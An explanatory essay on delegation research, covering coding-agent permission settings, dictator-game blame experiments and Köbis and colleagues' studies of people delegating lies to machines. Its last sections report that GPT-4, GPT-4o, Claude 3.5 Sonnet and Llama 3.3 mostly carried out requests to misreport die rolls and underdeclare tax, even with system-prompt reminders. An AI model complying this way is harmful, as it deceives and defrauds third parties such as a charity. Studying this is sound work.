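# Whether people hold delegated machine actions to looser or stricter standards than their own

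## Three standards and how experiments measure them

Economists and psychologists have long studied what changes when people delegate a task to someone else. People now also delegate to software that edits files, runs commands and sends messages on its own. Whether they hold its actions to the same standard as their own, or to a looser or stricter one, depends a good deal on which standard is meant.

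A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that writes code, runs commands and changes files for a developer. Suppose a developer asks one to tidy a database. The agent finds several thousand customer records that seem to be duplicates and proposes a command that deletes them. Before running it, the agent shows her a permission prompt, a request for a yes or no on this one action. If she says yes and the records were not duplicates, they are gone unless someone kept a backup. She may not notice for weeks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data and leave no trace in the code a developer later reviews.

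The developer here is the principal, the person who hands over the task. The software is her machine agent, and a colleague doing the same job would be a human agent.

One standard is permission, or what she lets the agent do. She wanted the database tidy, and deletion was the agent's idea; it could have merged or archived the records. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegation failures, makes the general point that users hand over considerable authority over how the agent does a task, as well as the task itself. She holds the agent to a looser standard of permission than herself if she lets it delete records without a backup when she would never do so by hand.

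A separate standard is the acceptable error rate, the share of an agent's actions that a person says she would tolerate being wrong, such as one deletion in a hundred, one in ten thousand, or none. If she forgives herself a mistake every month but stops using the agent after its first, she holds it to a stricter standard than herself.

Researchers also measure who people think is at fault if the data are lost. Felt responsibility is how far the developer considers herself answerable for the loss. Blame is an observer's judgement. Her manager, for example, may blame her, the company that sells the agent, or whoever gave the agent access to live customer data.

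A person can easily be lax about permission and strict about error. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a user approves forty of an agent's commands a day without reading them, because reading is tedious and nearly all of them are harmless. Asked how often the agent may wrongly delete customer records, she says that even once in ten thousand commands would be too often. Her approvals and her error limit are related, since at forty commands a day an error rate of one in a thousand means a bad command every twenty-five working days, and one in ten thousand means roughly one a year. But she has probably never done that calculation, and nobody could work out her acceptable error rate from her approvals. It is just as possible to be strict about permission and lax about error, like a colleague who reads every command but isn't bothered when one goes wrong, because people delete the wrong rows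 too.

### Looser than whose standard?

Researchers have used two benchmarks to judge whether people hold delegated machine actions to looser or stricter standards: what people do themselves, and what they accept from another person doing the same job. Many experiments measure the first with a self-action condition, a comparison group in which participants do the task themselves.

The difference matters more than it may seem. Let S be the share of developers who would go ahead without a backup when typing the deletion themselves, H the share who would let a colleague do so, and M the share who would let a coding agent do so. Then

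M − S = (H − S) + (M − H)

where H − S is the effect of delegating to anybody at all, and M − H is the effect of the delegate being a machine. Suppose S is 10% and H and M are both 40%. A researcher who compares the agent with the self-action condition reports that people loosen their standards by thirty points for machines. A researcher who compares the agent with the colleague reports no difference. Both are right. The signs can even disagree: if S is 40%, H is 10% and M is 25%, people are stricter with the machine than with themselves and looser with it than with a colleague. So a study that observed only S and M cannot tell us whether the machine as such made any difference, and a study that observed only H and M cannot tell us whether people relaxed their own standards.

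The same problem affects research on advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, grant that comparing an algorithm with oneself has some appeal, since managers and consumers often choose between their own conclusion and an algorithm's output. But people discount advice from anyone, and they tend to overrate their own judgement. When someone chooses their own estimate over an algorithm's, a researcher therefore cannot tell whether they distrust algorithms or trust themselves too much.

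One of their experiments was designed to separate the two. Participants estimated the rank of a US state by its number of departing airline passengers, for a bonus of ten cents to a dollar depending on accuracy. Some chose whether their own estimate or a statistical model's would decide the bonus, and the others chose between the model's estimate and another participant's.

A fair comparison between machine and human agents also requires that principals instruct both in the same way. In some experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants instructed a machine by choosing its training data or setting a dial, which is not how people instruct each other. To compare machine agents with human agents, the researchers switched to written instructions in ordinary language, which both could receive. They also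 warn that even if people ask a machine to do things they would not do themselves, they might ask at least as much of a person.

"Algorithm aversion" usually means rejecting an algorithm's decisions more often than a human's, and "algorithm appreciation" means preferring an algorithm's advice. But Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, find no shared understanding of what the terms mean or how to measure them. Checking which of S, H and M each study's researchers observed is therefore safer than relying on the label.

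### What the measures can and cannot show

Köbis and colleagues studied incentivised choices, which change how much money the participant takes home. They used the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty. A participant sees ten die rolls in private and earns one cent for each reported one and six cents for each reported six, so lying can earn more money. Participants report the rolls themselves in the self-action condition and instruct a machine agent to report them in the others. A typed number can't be compared directly with a dial setting that instructs a machine, so the researchers classified each participant as honest, a partial cheater or a full cheater.

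The method is useful because participants face a real temptation and real discomfort at seeing themselves, or being seen, as having acted wrongly. But the stakes are at most sixty cents, and no identifiable person gets hurt. Reassuringly, behaviour in the task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, though both are quite different from wiping a table of customer data.

Payment can also sharpen a measure of reliance. In several of their experiments Logg and colleagues asked for an estimate, gave advice, asked again, and computed the weight on advice:

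(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a stranger in a photograph weighs 183 pounds, is told 163 and settles on 173 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 50%. Every participant saw the same number, labelled as coming either from people or from an algorithm, so any difference in the weight they gave it must come from the label. This measures how much people rely on a source before they know its record, but not how many mistakes they would tolerate afterwards.

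To measure blame, economists favor costly punishment, in which observers give up some of their own money to take money from someone else. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put people in groups of four with twenty points to divide. A principal could choose an equal split of five points each, or an unequal one that gave nine each to the principal and a human agent and one each to two receivers. The principal could also delegate the decision to the agent. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend a point to remove up to seven points from the other players, in any combination. All receivers stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation, so the researchers learned how each would punish both direct and delegated unfair choices.

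Punishment is useful evidence because receivers must pay to punish, whereas stating an opinion is free. But people punish for several reasons. A receiver may simply dislike unequal outcomes, or may want to hit back at an unkind intention, without any settled view about who was responsible. Bartling and Fischbacher therefore worked out how receivers would punish under each motive and compared those predictions with the actual punishments. Their receivers were also victims, and an outside observer might judge more coolly. Machines are harder to study with this method because software has no earnings to lose. Similarly, in one version of the game the principal could delegate to a die, and receivers could still fine only the human players.

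Ratings of imagined scenarios are cheaper to collect and far more flexible. A researcher can describe a lost database, or a crash that would be unethical to stage, and vary only whether a person or a machine gave the command that caused it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked respondents how much they would trust an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both with each activity, which allows a comparison between machines and other people. But *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) raises the objection that preferences stated in surveys may not match the decisions people make in the moment. This objection applies especially to permission, where the real decision takes a second and comes in the middle of other work.

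In surveys of acceptable error, respondents state what error rate they would tolerate from a machine doing a particular job and what rate they would tolerate from a person. The answers are percentages, which are easy to compare but also easy to give without much thought. Few respondents know how often people make mistakes at the job, they lose nothing by demanding perfection, and a single percentage does not distinguish a harmless leftover duplicate from a deleted customer record. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) instead showed participants an algorithm's mistakes and then let them choose whether to keep relying on it. This method captures a reaction to error, but it does not yield a rate that participants would call acceptable.

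Researchers can also ask people about their habits. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. The researchers treat the answers as perceptions. A developer who approves commands absent-mindedly is unlikely to know exactly how often it happens.

Usage records don't depend on people's memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from people working on real projects, tracking measures such as how long Claude Code worked before stopping, how often users let every action through automatically, and how often they interrupted. However, the data come from one company's products, and a model classified them because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations. Some human review may also happen downstream, where the company cannot see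 it. Usage records usually lack a self-action condition as well, so they can't be compared with what the same developer would have typed by hand. A recorded approval could also come from someone who read the command and found it harmless or from someone who never looked.

Experiments can fill some of these gaps. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues logged 73 students as they worked through sixteen tasks on a website, three of which involved deleting a post or a user. One group worked mainly through an AI assistant, one worked however they liked, and one worked by hand, which gives the study a proper self-action condition. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic paid 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving that prompt is much harder to excuse.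 But both studies used environments set up for the purpose, where a wrong deletion would have little consequence for the participant, and Anthropic was testing a product it sells.

### How a coding agent asks for permission

Records of approvals are hard to interpret without knowing when an agent has to ask. OpenAI's guide to Codex, *Agent approvals & security*, distinguishes the sandbox, through which the operating system limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask for permission. Under the usual settings for a project under version control, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks before it changes anything outside the folder or uses the network.

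Anthropic's *permission modes* describes the modes that Claude Code users can choose from. In Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it investigates and writes a plan, which the user approves before any edits begin. Auto mode uses automated review, in which a second AI model allows or blocks actions in the user's place, although reading files and editing the project's own files mostly skip this check. Another mode switches off nearly all prompts and checks. In any mode, users can add standing rules, such as one that forbids a particular command.

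Many users change these settings. The approval default determines what happens to an agent's action when the user hasn't. The default can be to ask, to allow, or to check automatically, and it can change without the user doing anything. In February 2026, Claude Code's default was to ask. In August, Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans, and it has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions on all plans. Codex can use automated review too, but by default its approval requests go to the user. Changes in the default make usage records harder to interpret. Early in 2026, a Claude Code user whose commands ran without a person approving each one had changed a setting or approved them in advance. By the end of the year, the same record could come from a user who had done neither.

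What happens to the developer with the untidy database therefore depends on her software. In Manual mode, she gets the prompt and has to decide. With Codex's usual settings, a command that deletes records from a database file inside the project folder could run without a prompt, but one aimed at a remote server needs her approval because it uses the network. In auto mode, the reviewing model allows or blocks the command. Anthropic's list of actions blocked by default includes deleting a stateful resource (roughly, anything that stores data) that the agent did not create in that session and the user did not name. She can lift many such blocks by naming, in the conversation, both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, but "Tidy the database" names neither.

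## What happens when people delegate to other people

Economists were measuring H − S, the effect of delegating to anybody, long before coding agents existed. Most used some version of the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another player, who has to accept the division. A purely selfish dictator would keep all the money, but many people share it. In Bartling and Fischbacher's four-player version, 35% of principals chose the equal split when there was no delegation or punishment, even though it cost each of them four points, or about $9.60.

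*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Kandul and Kirchkamp (2016) point out in *Do I care if others lie?* that the agents had no direct incentive to favour their principals. Even so, the agents served the principals' financial interests better than the principals did when deciding for themselves.

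Hamman and colleagues attribute this to delegation spreading responsibility so thin that nobody feels much of it. The principal didn't divide the money, and the agent was only doing a job. Repetition probably contributes too, because a principal who dislikes an agent's generosity can hire a different agent next time without ever saying that she wants the recipient to get less. She can then truthfully deny having asked for the wrong that was done.

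People who choose to delegate also seem to differ from people who don't. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Kujal reports an experiment in which principals could divide the money themselves or pass the decision to an agent. They kept the decision nearly half the time, and when they did, they gave less than the agents did and less than dictators in the standard game, who cannot delegate. People who delegated in more than half of the rounds gave more than people who delegated less often, so the more generous principals tended to be the ones who delegated. This is a problem for any estimate of H − S that lets people choose whether to delegate, because it compares different people as well as different ways of deciding.

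### Whom the receivers punish

Recipients in the standard dictator game can't retaliate, but Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers could pay one point to deduct up to seven from the other players. An agent who was given the choice between the equal split and the unequal one (nine points each for principal and agent, one for each receiver) had to make it themselves. Participants read neutral wording about "allocation 1" and reducing points, with no mention of unfairness or punishment.

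When a principal chose the unequal split herself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from her and 0.75 from the agent, who had done nothing. When she delegated and the agent chose the unequal split, receivers took an average of 3.96 points from the agent and 1.31 from her. Delegating reduced her punishment by about 70%. Individual receivers varied a lot. When the principal chose the unequal split herself, 29 of 71 receivers took all seven points from her, and 19 took nothing from anybody.

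Receivers also penalized the principal for bad luck. When she delegated, she lost 0.24 points if her agent was fair and 1.31 if the agent was unfair, even though she had done the same thing in both cases.

Delegating was the most profitable choice for principals. After punishment, they could expect 5.93 points from delegating, compared with 4.80 from choosing the equal split and 4.73 from choosing the unequal one. Agents did much worse. An agent who chose the unequal split kept about 5.04 points on average after punishment, only a quarter of a point more than one who chose the equal split. In a ten-round version, receivers never changed how they punished, but principals seem to have learned that delegating was more profitable. They delegated 53% of the time in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five.

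This experiment gives little evidence that delegation makes people behave worse. When receivers could punish, the unequal split came about in 38% of groups where the principal had to decide and 39% where she could delegate, so the option to delegate changed who made the unfair choice but hardly changed how often someone made it. Without punishment, the share rose from 65% to 80%, but with about 35 groups in each condition, that rise could easily be chance.

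The punishment pattern looks solid. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) reproduced it online with American students in *Receiving Credit*. In another version, receivers could give rewards instead, and they rewarded a principal more for choosing the equal split herself than for delegating to an agent who chose it. Delegating therefore reduces the credit a person gets as well as the blame. This fits Machiavelli's advice that princes should leave unpopular measures to others and grant favours themselves.

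### A measure of responsibility

Bartling and Fischbacher wanted to predict who would be punished and how much. Their measure of responsibility starts from an observer's belief about how people usually play the game, which implies some probability of the unequal split before anyone has moved. Each move then raises or lowers that probability, and it reaches 1 when someone chooses the unequal split. A player's responsibility is their share of the total increase. The measure assigns none to chance or to a player who lowered the probability. If the outcome is the equal split, nobody is responsible.

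Let α be the share of all principals who choose the unequal split themselves, δ the share who delegate, and β the share of agents who choose the unequal split once they have the choice. The probability of the unequal split at the start is

P = α + δβ

A principal who chooses the unequal split directly takes the probability from P to 1 on her own, so her responsibility is 1. If she delegates, she takes it from P to β, and an agent who then chooses the unequal split takes it from β to 1. As long as β is larger than P, this gives

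principal's responsibility = (β − P) / (1 − P)

agent's responsibility = (1 − β) / (1 − P)

If β is smaller than P, the principal made the unequal split less likely by delegating, and the agent bears all the responsibility.

In the experiment, 6 of 36 principals chose the unequal split themselves (α = 0.17) and 20 delegated (δ = 0.56). Of the 20 agents they delegated to, 8 chose the unequal split (β = 0.40), so the overall share of unequal splits was P = 0.39.

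| | Principal chooses the unequal split | Principal delegates, agent chooses the unequal split |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Probability after the principal's move | 1 | 0.40 |
| Probability after the agent's move | no move | 1 |
| Principal's responsibility | 1 | 0.02 |
| Agent's responsibility | 0 | 0.98 |
| Average points taken from the principal | 4.27 | 1.31 |
| Average points taken from the agent | 0.75 | 3.96 |

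The delegating principal bears so little responsibility because agents in this game were about as fair as everyone else, so delegating barely changed the odds of an unequal split. If 90% of agents had chosen the unequal split, with α and δ unchanged, P would be 0.67 and a principal who delegated would bear 70% of the responsibility. If every agent had chosen it, she would bear all of the responsibility. On this measure, delegating shifts responsibility only to the extent that the agent might have chosen differently.

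On its own, the measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of how unkind each player's intention was and 21% for a measure of the outcome alone. But it understates the delegating principal's responsibility, assigning her 2% when she lost about a quarter of the points receivers took from the pair. Bartling and Fischbacher explain that she could have guaranteed the equal split and chose not to. An agent whose principal picks the unequal split never had that opportunity, and receivers took less from him. The measure leaves out neglected opportunities because it counts only changes in probability.

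Delegating to a die worked less well for the principal than delegating to a person. In that version, the die picked the unequal split 40% of the time, which matched the human agents. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the principal, compared with 4.64 if she had chosen the unequal split herself, so she avoided only about a third of the punishment. It is a bit surprising that she avoided any, since there was nobody else to blame. (A machine agent is neither a colleague nor a die, and whether observers punish its principal in the same way is a separate question.)

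### Intermediaries with little or no say

The measure predicts punishment less well when the agent can't be fair. In an extension of the game, a dictator with $20 to divide could pass the decision to an intermediary whose only options were two unfair divisions. An unfair outcome was certain by the time the intermediary chose, so the measure assigns the intermediary no responsibility. Receivers punished the intermediary anyway, and more heavily than when the dictator chose one of the unfair divisions directly. They also punished the dictator less, and dictators who were selfish through an intermediary ended up with more money than those who were selfish directly. The intermediary did not receive this extra punishment when they could only trigger a random draw between the two unfair divisions. Apparently, making a choice is enough to attract blame, even if it can't affect whether the result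 is fair.

Receivers in these games have a limited number of points and somebody else to spend them on, but an experiment by Coffman, which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, suggests that this isn't the only reason principals escape punishment. The dictator could either play an ordinary dictator game with $10 or take money from an intermediary, who then had to share whatever was left with the recipient. A fourth player watched and could punish only the dictator. Dictators who took the whole $10 from the intermediary, leaving nothing for the recipient, received less punishment than dictators who kept everything directly. The fourth player had lost no money, so this leniency isn't limited to victims.

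A similar pattern appears outside games about money. Kandul and Kirchkamp cite several moral psychology studies in which people perceived a bad outcome as more harmful when it came from direct rather than indirect action.

However, a go-between can help the principal only to a limited extent. In *Shifting Blame?* (Garofalo and Rott, 2018), the principal always decided how to divide €20, in the same proportions as before, and only the communication of that decision was delegated. Either she or a spokesperson sent the receivers one of two ready-made messages. After an unequal split, one message expressed regret, while the other cited need and suggested that the receivers would have done the same. Each receiver could pay a euro to take up to €3.50 from the principal and up to €3.50 from the spokesperson.

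After an unequal split, 66% of receivers punished someone when a spokesperson broke the news, compared with 45% when the principal did. Garofalo and Rott conclude that the wording, not the messenger, provoked the extra punishment. When the rules determined who delivered the news, 65% of spokespeople chose the message of regret, compared with 19% of principals. Receivers disliked that message whoever sent it, with 69% punishing after hearing it from a spokesperson and 75% after hearing it from a principal. Garofalo and Rott are probably right, but the 75% is only six of eight receivers, so their data can't separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message very precisely.

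Garofalo and Rott think regret annoyed receivers because they took it as an attempt to dodge the blame. Consistent with this, the wording made almost no difference in sessions where receivers had to take the same amount from both players, so that blame could not shift from one to the other. Using a spokesperson also did little to protect the principal from punishment. Where receivers could punish the two separately, they took an average of €1.58 from the principal and €1.14 from the spokesperson, who had decided nothing. By contrast, the principals who delegated the decision itself lost a third as many points as their agents.

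### Moral cost or expected punishment?

A principal might delegate something unfair to reduce the discomfort of seeing herself, or being seen, as having acted wrongly. She might also delegate it because she expects other people to punish her less. With human agents, these two reasons usually favor the same choice. With a machine they might not, since handing a task to software could ease her conscience even if everyone else still blamed her for the result.

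The best evidence on expected punishment comes from Bartling and Fischbacher, who ran the same delegation game with and without a punishment stage. When receivers could punish, 56% of principals delegated, compared with 17% when they couldn't. Discomfort about acting unfairly can't easily explain that gap, because the unequal split was just as unfair to the receivers in both versions. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two motives, though, because a receiver who takes away points also lets the principal know that somebody thinks she acted wrongly, which is uncomfortable in itself. It's also unclear whether principals work out the likely punishment. In the game with the powerless intermediary, the researchers asked dictators what punishment they expected and found little connection between the answers and who delegated.

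Even without any threat of punishment, 17% of principals delegated. They could have had nine points for certain by choosing the unequal split, and they risked getting five if the agent chose fairly. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that these principals wanted the money without seeing themselves as greedy. If so, they delegated almost entirely to avoid moral discomfort, but this evidence comes from six people.

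Hamman and colleagues provide more evidence of the same kind, since their recipients couldn't punish anyone. The principals' only reasons to use an agent were to avoid discomfort or to get a more selfish division than they would have made themselves. But part of the drop in sharing may come from how the agents behaved once hired, so its size doesn't measure how uncomfortable anyone felt about acting selfishly.

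Kandul and Kirchkamp studied the principal's own motives more directly, using a game about lying. Two senders knew which of five boxes held a prize of about €8 for each of them, and which held about €4 for a receiver. The receiver saw only closed boxes and had to open one. Each sender wrote a message about where the receiver's prize was, and chose whether to send it or leave the job to the other sender. The receiver later learned whether the message was true and whether a sender had delegated it, but couldn't punish anyone.

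When all the prizes were in the same box, honesty cost the senders nothing, 98% of messages were true, and senders delegated 10% of the time. When the prizes were in different boxes, only 21% of messages were true, and senders delegated 31% of the time. The senders in the first case had nothing to feel bad about, so those who delegated must have had some other reason, such as indifference. The temptation to lie accounts for the difference of about twenty percentage points. In an earlier version of the game by Erat, as Kandul and Kirchkamp report it, senders also delegated more when lies cost the receiver more, but they did not become more honest.

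When lying was profitable, 47% of the senders who had written a true message delegated, compared with 27% of those who had written a lie, although the gap appeared only as the experiment went on. This makes sense if senders delegate to avoid lying themselves. A sender who is willing to lie can do it herself and be sure of the message, whereas one who is unwilling can delegate and will probably profit from someone else's lie.

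After each round, senders could give some of their winnings to a different receiver. Those who delegated gave more than those who lied directly. Kandul and Kirchkamp had predicted the opposite, reasoning that senders who delegated would have less to make up for. Delegating a lie may still leave some guilt, or the people who delegate may simply be more generous, as they were in Kujal's experiment.

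## What people ask machines to do when dishonesty pays

In Kandul and Kirchkamp's game, a sender who didn't want to lie could delegate the message to another person. Köbis and colleagues let people delegate a profitable lie to a machine, and varied how precisely they had to specify it. They ran thirteen experiments, grouped into four studies. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports more than 8,000 participants in total.

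### The die-roll task

In the classic die-roll task, people roll a real die in private, so researchers never learn what any one person rolled and can only tell when a group has reported too many sixes. Köbis and colleagues instead showed everyone the same series of rolls on a screen: 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1, 3. Participants earned a cent per point reported, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Because the researchers knew the true rolls, they could tell who had lied and by how much. But people tend to report more honestly when the roll appears on a screen, probably because they suspect that someone can check.

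In study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to report die rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote rules stating what the machine should report for each number on the die. Others trained the machine by choosing a dataset in which the reports always matched the rolls, were sometimes higher, or were always six. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The software turned the dial position into a target total between 35 and 60, then altered rolls at random until they added up to it, so people using the dial didn't have to say which rolls to change.

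The datasets were slightly vague by design, each listing ten rolls but only five reports. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each dataset would do, the most common answers were right, so there can't have been much doubt about what the machine would learn.

| How the rolls got reported | What counted as honest | Honest share | 95% confidence intervals (studies 1 and 2) | Honest share if everyone chose at random |
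|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant reports each roll | Every report matches the roll | about 95% | 90–98%, 93–99% | practically 0% |
| Participant writes a rule for each number | Every rule keeps the number unchanged | about 75% | 67–81%, 67–84% | practically 0% |
| Participant chooses training data | The dataset with matching reports | about 50% | 43–60%, 37–58% | 33% |
| Participant sets a dial | The "maximize accuracy" end | about 15% | 8–19%, 10–25% | 14% |

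Köbis and colleagues had predicted most of this pattern from plausible deniability. A participant who cheats by writing rules must specify that a one should become a six, whereas one who turns the dial towards profit only asks for profit and leaves the rest to the machine. The researchers see something similar in a rental-pricing algorithm that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and allegedly fixed prices unlawfully.

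The researchers had not predicted that people writing rules would cheat so much more than people reporting for themselves. Deniability can't easily explain the gap of twenty percentage points, since a rule that turns ones into sixes is an explicit lie. Part of the gap may come from deciding everything at once rather than from using a machine. To earn the full 60 cents by hand, a participant has to look at eight rolls and type a false number each time. Someone writing rules fills in one short table, and the false numbers in it aren't about any particular roll. No group in the experiment set its own reports in advance, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of deciding everything at once.

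Study 2 repeated the experiment with 801 people but made delegation optional. Among those who delegated, the shares who stayed honest were nearly the same as before. This is reassuring because people who choose to delegate may differ from those who don't, as they did in Kujal's dictator game.

About half the participants in every group delegated (104 of 195 with rules, 103 of 201 with training data and 99 of 200 with the dial), though the researchers had also expected more people to delegate when the interface was vague. These participants showed no sign of seeking out deniability, but people seem to use it when an interface provides it.

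### Does the dial measure dishonesty?

Participants using the dial count as honest at only one of its seven positions, and moving it even one notch from there counts as partial cheating. If everyone set the dial at random, about 14% would choose the honest end, nearly the same as the share Köbis and colleagues observed. Their 15% figure could therefore reflect either cheating or inattention. The training-data condition has a milder version of this problem, because a third of random choices would be honest.

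The main findings held in two checks. In one, the researchers repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the numbers actually reported, so that a small turn of the dial counted as a small exaggeration. In the other, they ran a separate experiment with new dial labels, which ran from "not prioritize profit at all" to "fully prioritize profit", in case people had misunderstood "maximize accuracy" or thought they could reasonably trade accuracy off.

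These checks deal with the scoring and the wording, but not with careless participants. Someone who sets the dial at random inflates the total on average, so the continuous measure would count them as cheating too. The share of people who chose the most dishonest setting is better evidence of deliberate cheating. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, over 84% of the people who used the dial were dishonest, and between a third and a half of them cheated to the fullest extent. Random choice would have put only about one in six of the dishonest settings at that extreme, so many people evidently cheated for the money.

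It is harder to say whether participants thought they were doing anything wrong. The researchers supplied the dial and labelled one end "maximize profit", so a participant could reasonably conclude that this setting was permitted. The relabelled dial offered the same option in different words. Participants who thought the setting was permitted would see no need for an excuse. Answers about guilt could help distinguish them from participants who were using vagueness as an excuse, but Köbis and colleagues found no clear pattern when they asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt. The case for plausible deniability therefore rests mainly on the finding that honesty fell as the interfaces made instructions vaguer.

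The drop from 95% to 75% is probably the most trustworthy of these results. It is smaller than the others, but it can't be explained by people absent-mindedly leaving a dial in the middle, because they had to ask for a one to become a six. The further drop to 15% is certainly a real change in behaviour, but it isn't a safe measure of how many people would knowingly ask a machine to lie.

### The same request to a person

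Studies 1 and 2 had no human agents, so they provide S and M but not H from the earlier notation, where each letter now stands for the share who cheat or ask for cheating. For study 3, the researchers therefore had 390 principals write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a chatbot and one for a person, and also report the rolls themselves. The principals did all three tasks in random order, knowing that one, chosen at random, would determine their pay. Beforehand they watched short videos of honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest reporting, so that people who had never used a chatbot would know it could follow such instructions.

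Afterwards, each principal said what they had expected each agent to report for ten given rolls, and the researchers used these answers to classify the instructions. About 25% asked for some degree of cheating, which is close to the rate among people who wrote rules and far below the rates for training data and the dial. Principals didn't ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of people (p = 0.12).

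If about 5% of people cheat when they report for themselves, as in studies 1 and 2, and about 25% ask for cheating from either kind of agent, then H − S is about twenty percentage points and M − H is close to zero. People loosened their standards because they were delegating, and whether they delegated to a machine or a person made little difference. This calculation is rough because the 5% comes from different participants. The experiment also can't rule out a modest difference between machines and people, because each principal wrote both sets of instructions in one sitting. Someone who has just written "report what you see" to a chatbot may write the same to a person to be consistent.

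The 25% figure is also uncertain, because principals may not admit what they wanted. A group of 98 outside raters, who didn't know which kind of agent each instruction was for, thought that 40% of the instructions asked for cheating. Most of the disagreement was about partial cheating, which raters saw in 25% of instructions and principals in only 10%. Perhaps some principals hinted at cheating and then claimed to have expected honest reports, using the vague wording for plausible deniability. But the raters may have been too suspicious, since the language model GPT-4 classified 26% of the same instructions as requests for cheating. Neither the raters nor GPT-4 found more dishonesty in the instructions meant for machines.

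Study 4 used a tax task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their earnings. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so someone who declared nothing kept everything they had earned. Unlike lying about dice, underreporting took money from a charity that most participants strongly supported.

This time, principals intended machine agents to declare less of their income (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but it amounts to only about 0.7 cents in unpaid tax for each dollar earned. Ratings by outsiders and GPT-4 again showed no difference between the two sets of instructions, so the gap appears in what principals said they wanted but not in the words an agent would have read. Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points could still add up to a lot of money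 across a whole tax system. The analysis leaves out 257 of the 993 people recruited because their instructions made no sense. Most of them had misunderstood the task and asked the agent to apply the tax or change the rate.

The gap between machines and people was more worrying when principals could choose an agent instead of instructing one. In a supplementary experiment, principals saw how human and machine agents had reported past die rolls and picked one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, much as principals in Hamman and colleagues' study hired agents who shared less. But they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent when it was a machine. Choosing an agent by its track record requires no instructions, so it may be the most deniable of these ways to delegate.

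### What agents do with a dishonest request

To test whether human agents would carry out requests to cheat, Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and gave each of them four principals' instructions. For one instruction, drawn at random, agents earned five cents for every roll they reported as the principal had expected. If that principal wanted ten sixes and only two of the ten rolls were sixes, an agent who complied earned 50 cents, while one who reported honestly earned 10.

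When instructions in the die-roll task asked for full cheating, as in "please cheat for the maximum", 42% of human agents complied, compared with 93% of GPT-4's responses. In the tax task, 26% of human agents and 61% of GPT-4's responses complied. Both kinds of agent nearly always followed honest instructions in the die-roll task, so the humans who didn't cheat weren't just careless or contrary.

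GPT-4 still complied and many people still refused when the researchers gave human agents the instructions meant for machines and vice versa, without telling either who the intended reader was. The gap also remained when outside raters, rather than the principals, decided which instructions counted as requests to cheat. These results make it less likely that the gap arose because principals write differently to machines, or because people sometimes miss a hint that a language model picks up.

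When asked to declare no income in the tax task, human agents and GPT-4 were equally likely to refuse outright and declare the full income, at 35% each. Köbis and colleagues' breakdown of the responses shows that human agents declared part of the income 39% of the time, whereas GPT-4 did so only 4% of the time and declared nothing in the remaining cases. Human agents' lower rate of full compliance therefore came from partial declarations rather than more outright refusals.

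The difference in compliance can matter more than any difference in requests. About 14% of the die-roll instructions for machines asked for full cheating. If GPT-4 carries out 93% of these, roughly 13 in every 100 delegated tasks end in a fully dishonest report, compared with about 6 in 100 if human agents receive the same instructions and carry out 42%. The number of fully dishonest reports more than doubles even though the principals are no less honest. Köbis and colleagues add that machines may also increase dishonesty just by making delegation cheap and frequent, although a machine may leave more evidence than a person would.

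These figures come from old models. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, comparing all four models in January 2025. In the die-roll task, Llama complied with 79% of requests for full cheating and the other three with 98%. Compliance was lower in the tax task, perhaps because tax evasion is a familiar wrong that developers train models to avoid, but it was still the most common response from every model.

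Reminders helped to varying degrees. The researchers tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a specific one stating that inaccurate reports are dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each either in the system prompt, where a company deploying the model would put its standing instructions, or at the end of the principal's own message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six combinations. The three newer models kept complying with requests to cheat in most cases unless the ban came at the end of the principal's message. This limits the ban's use as a safeguard, since a person who wants the machine to cheat is unlikely to add it.

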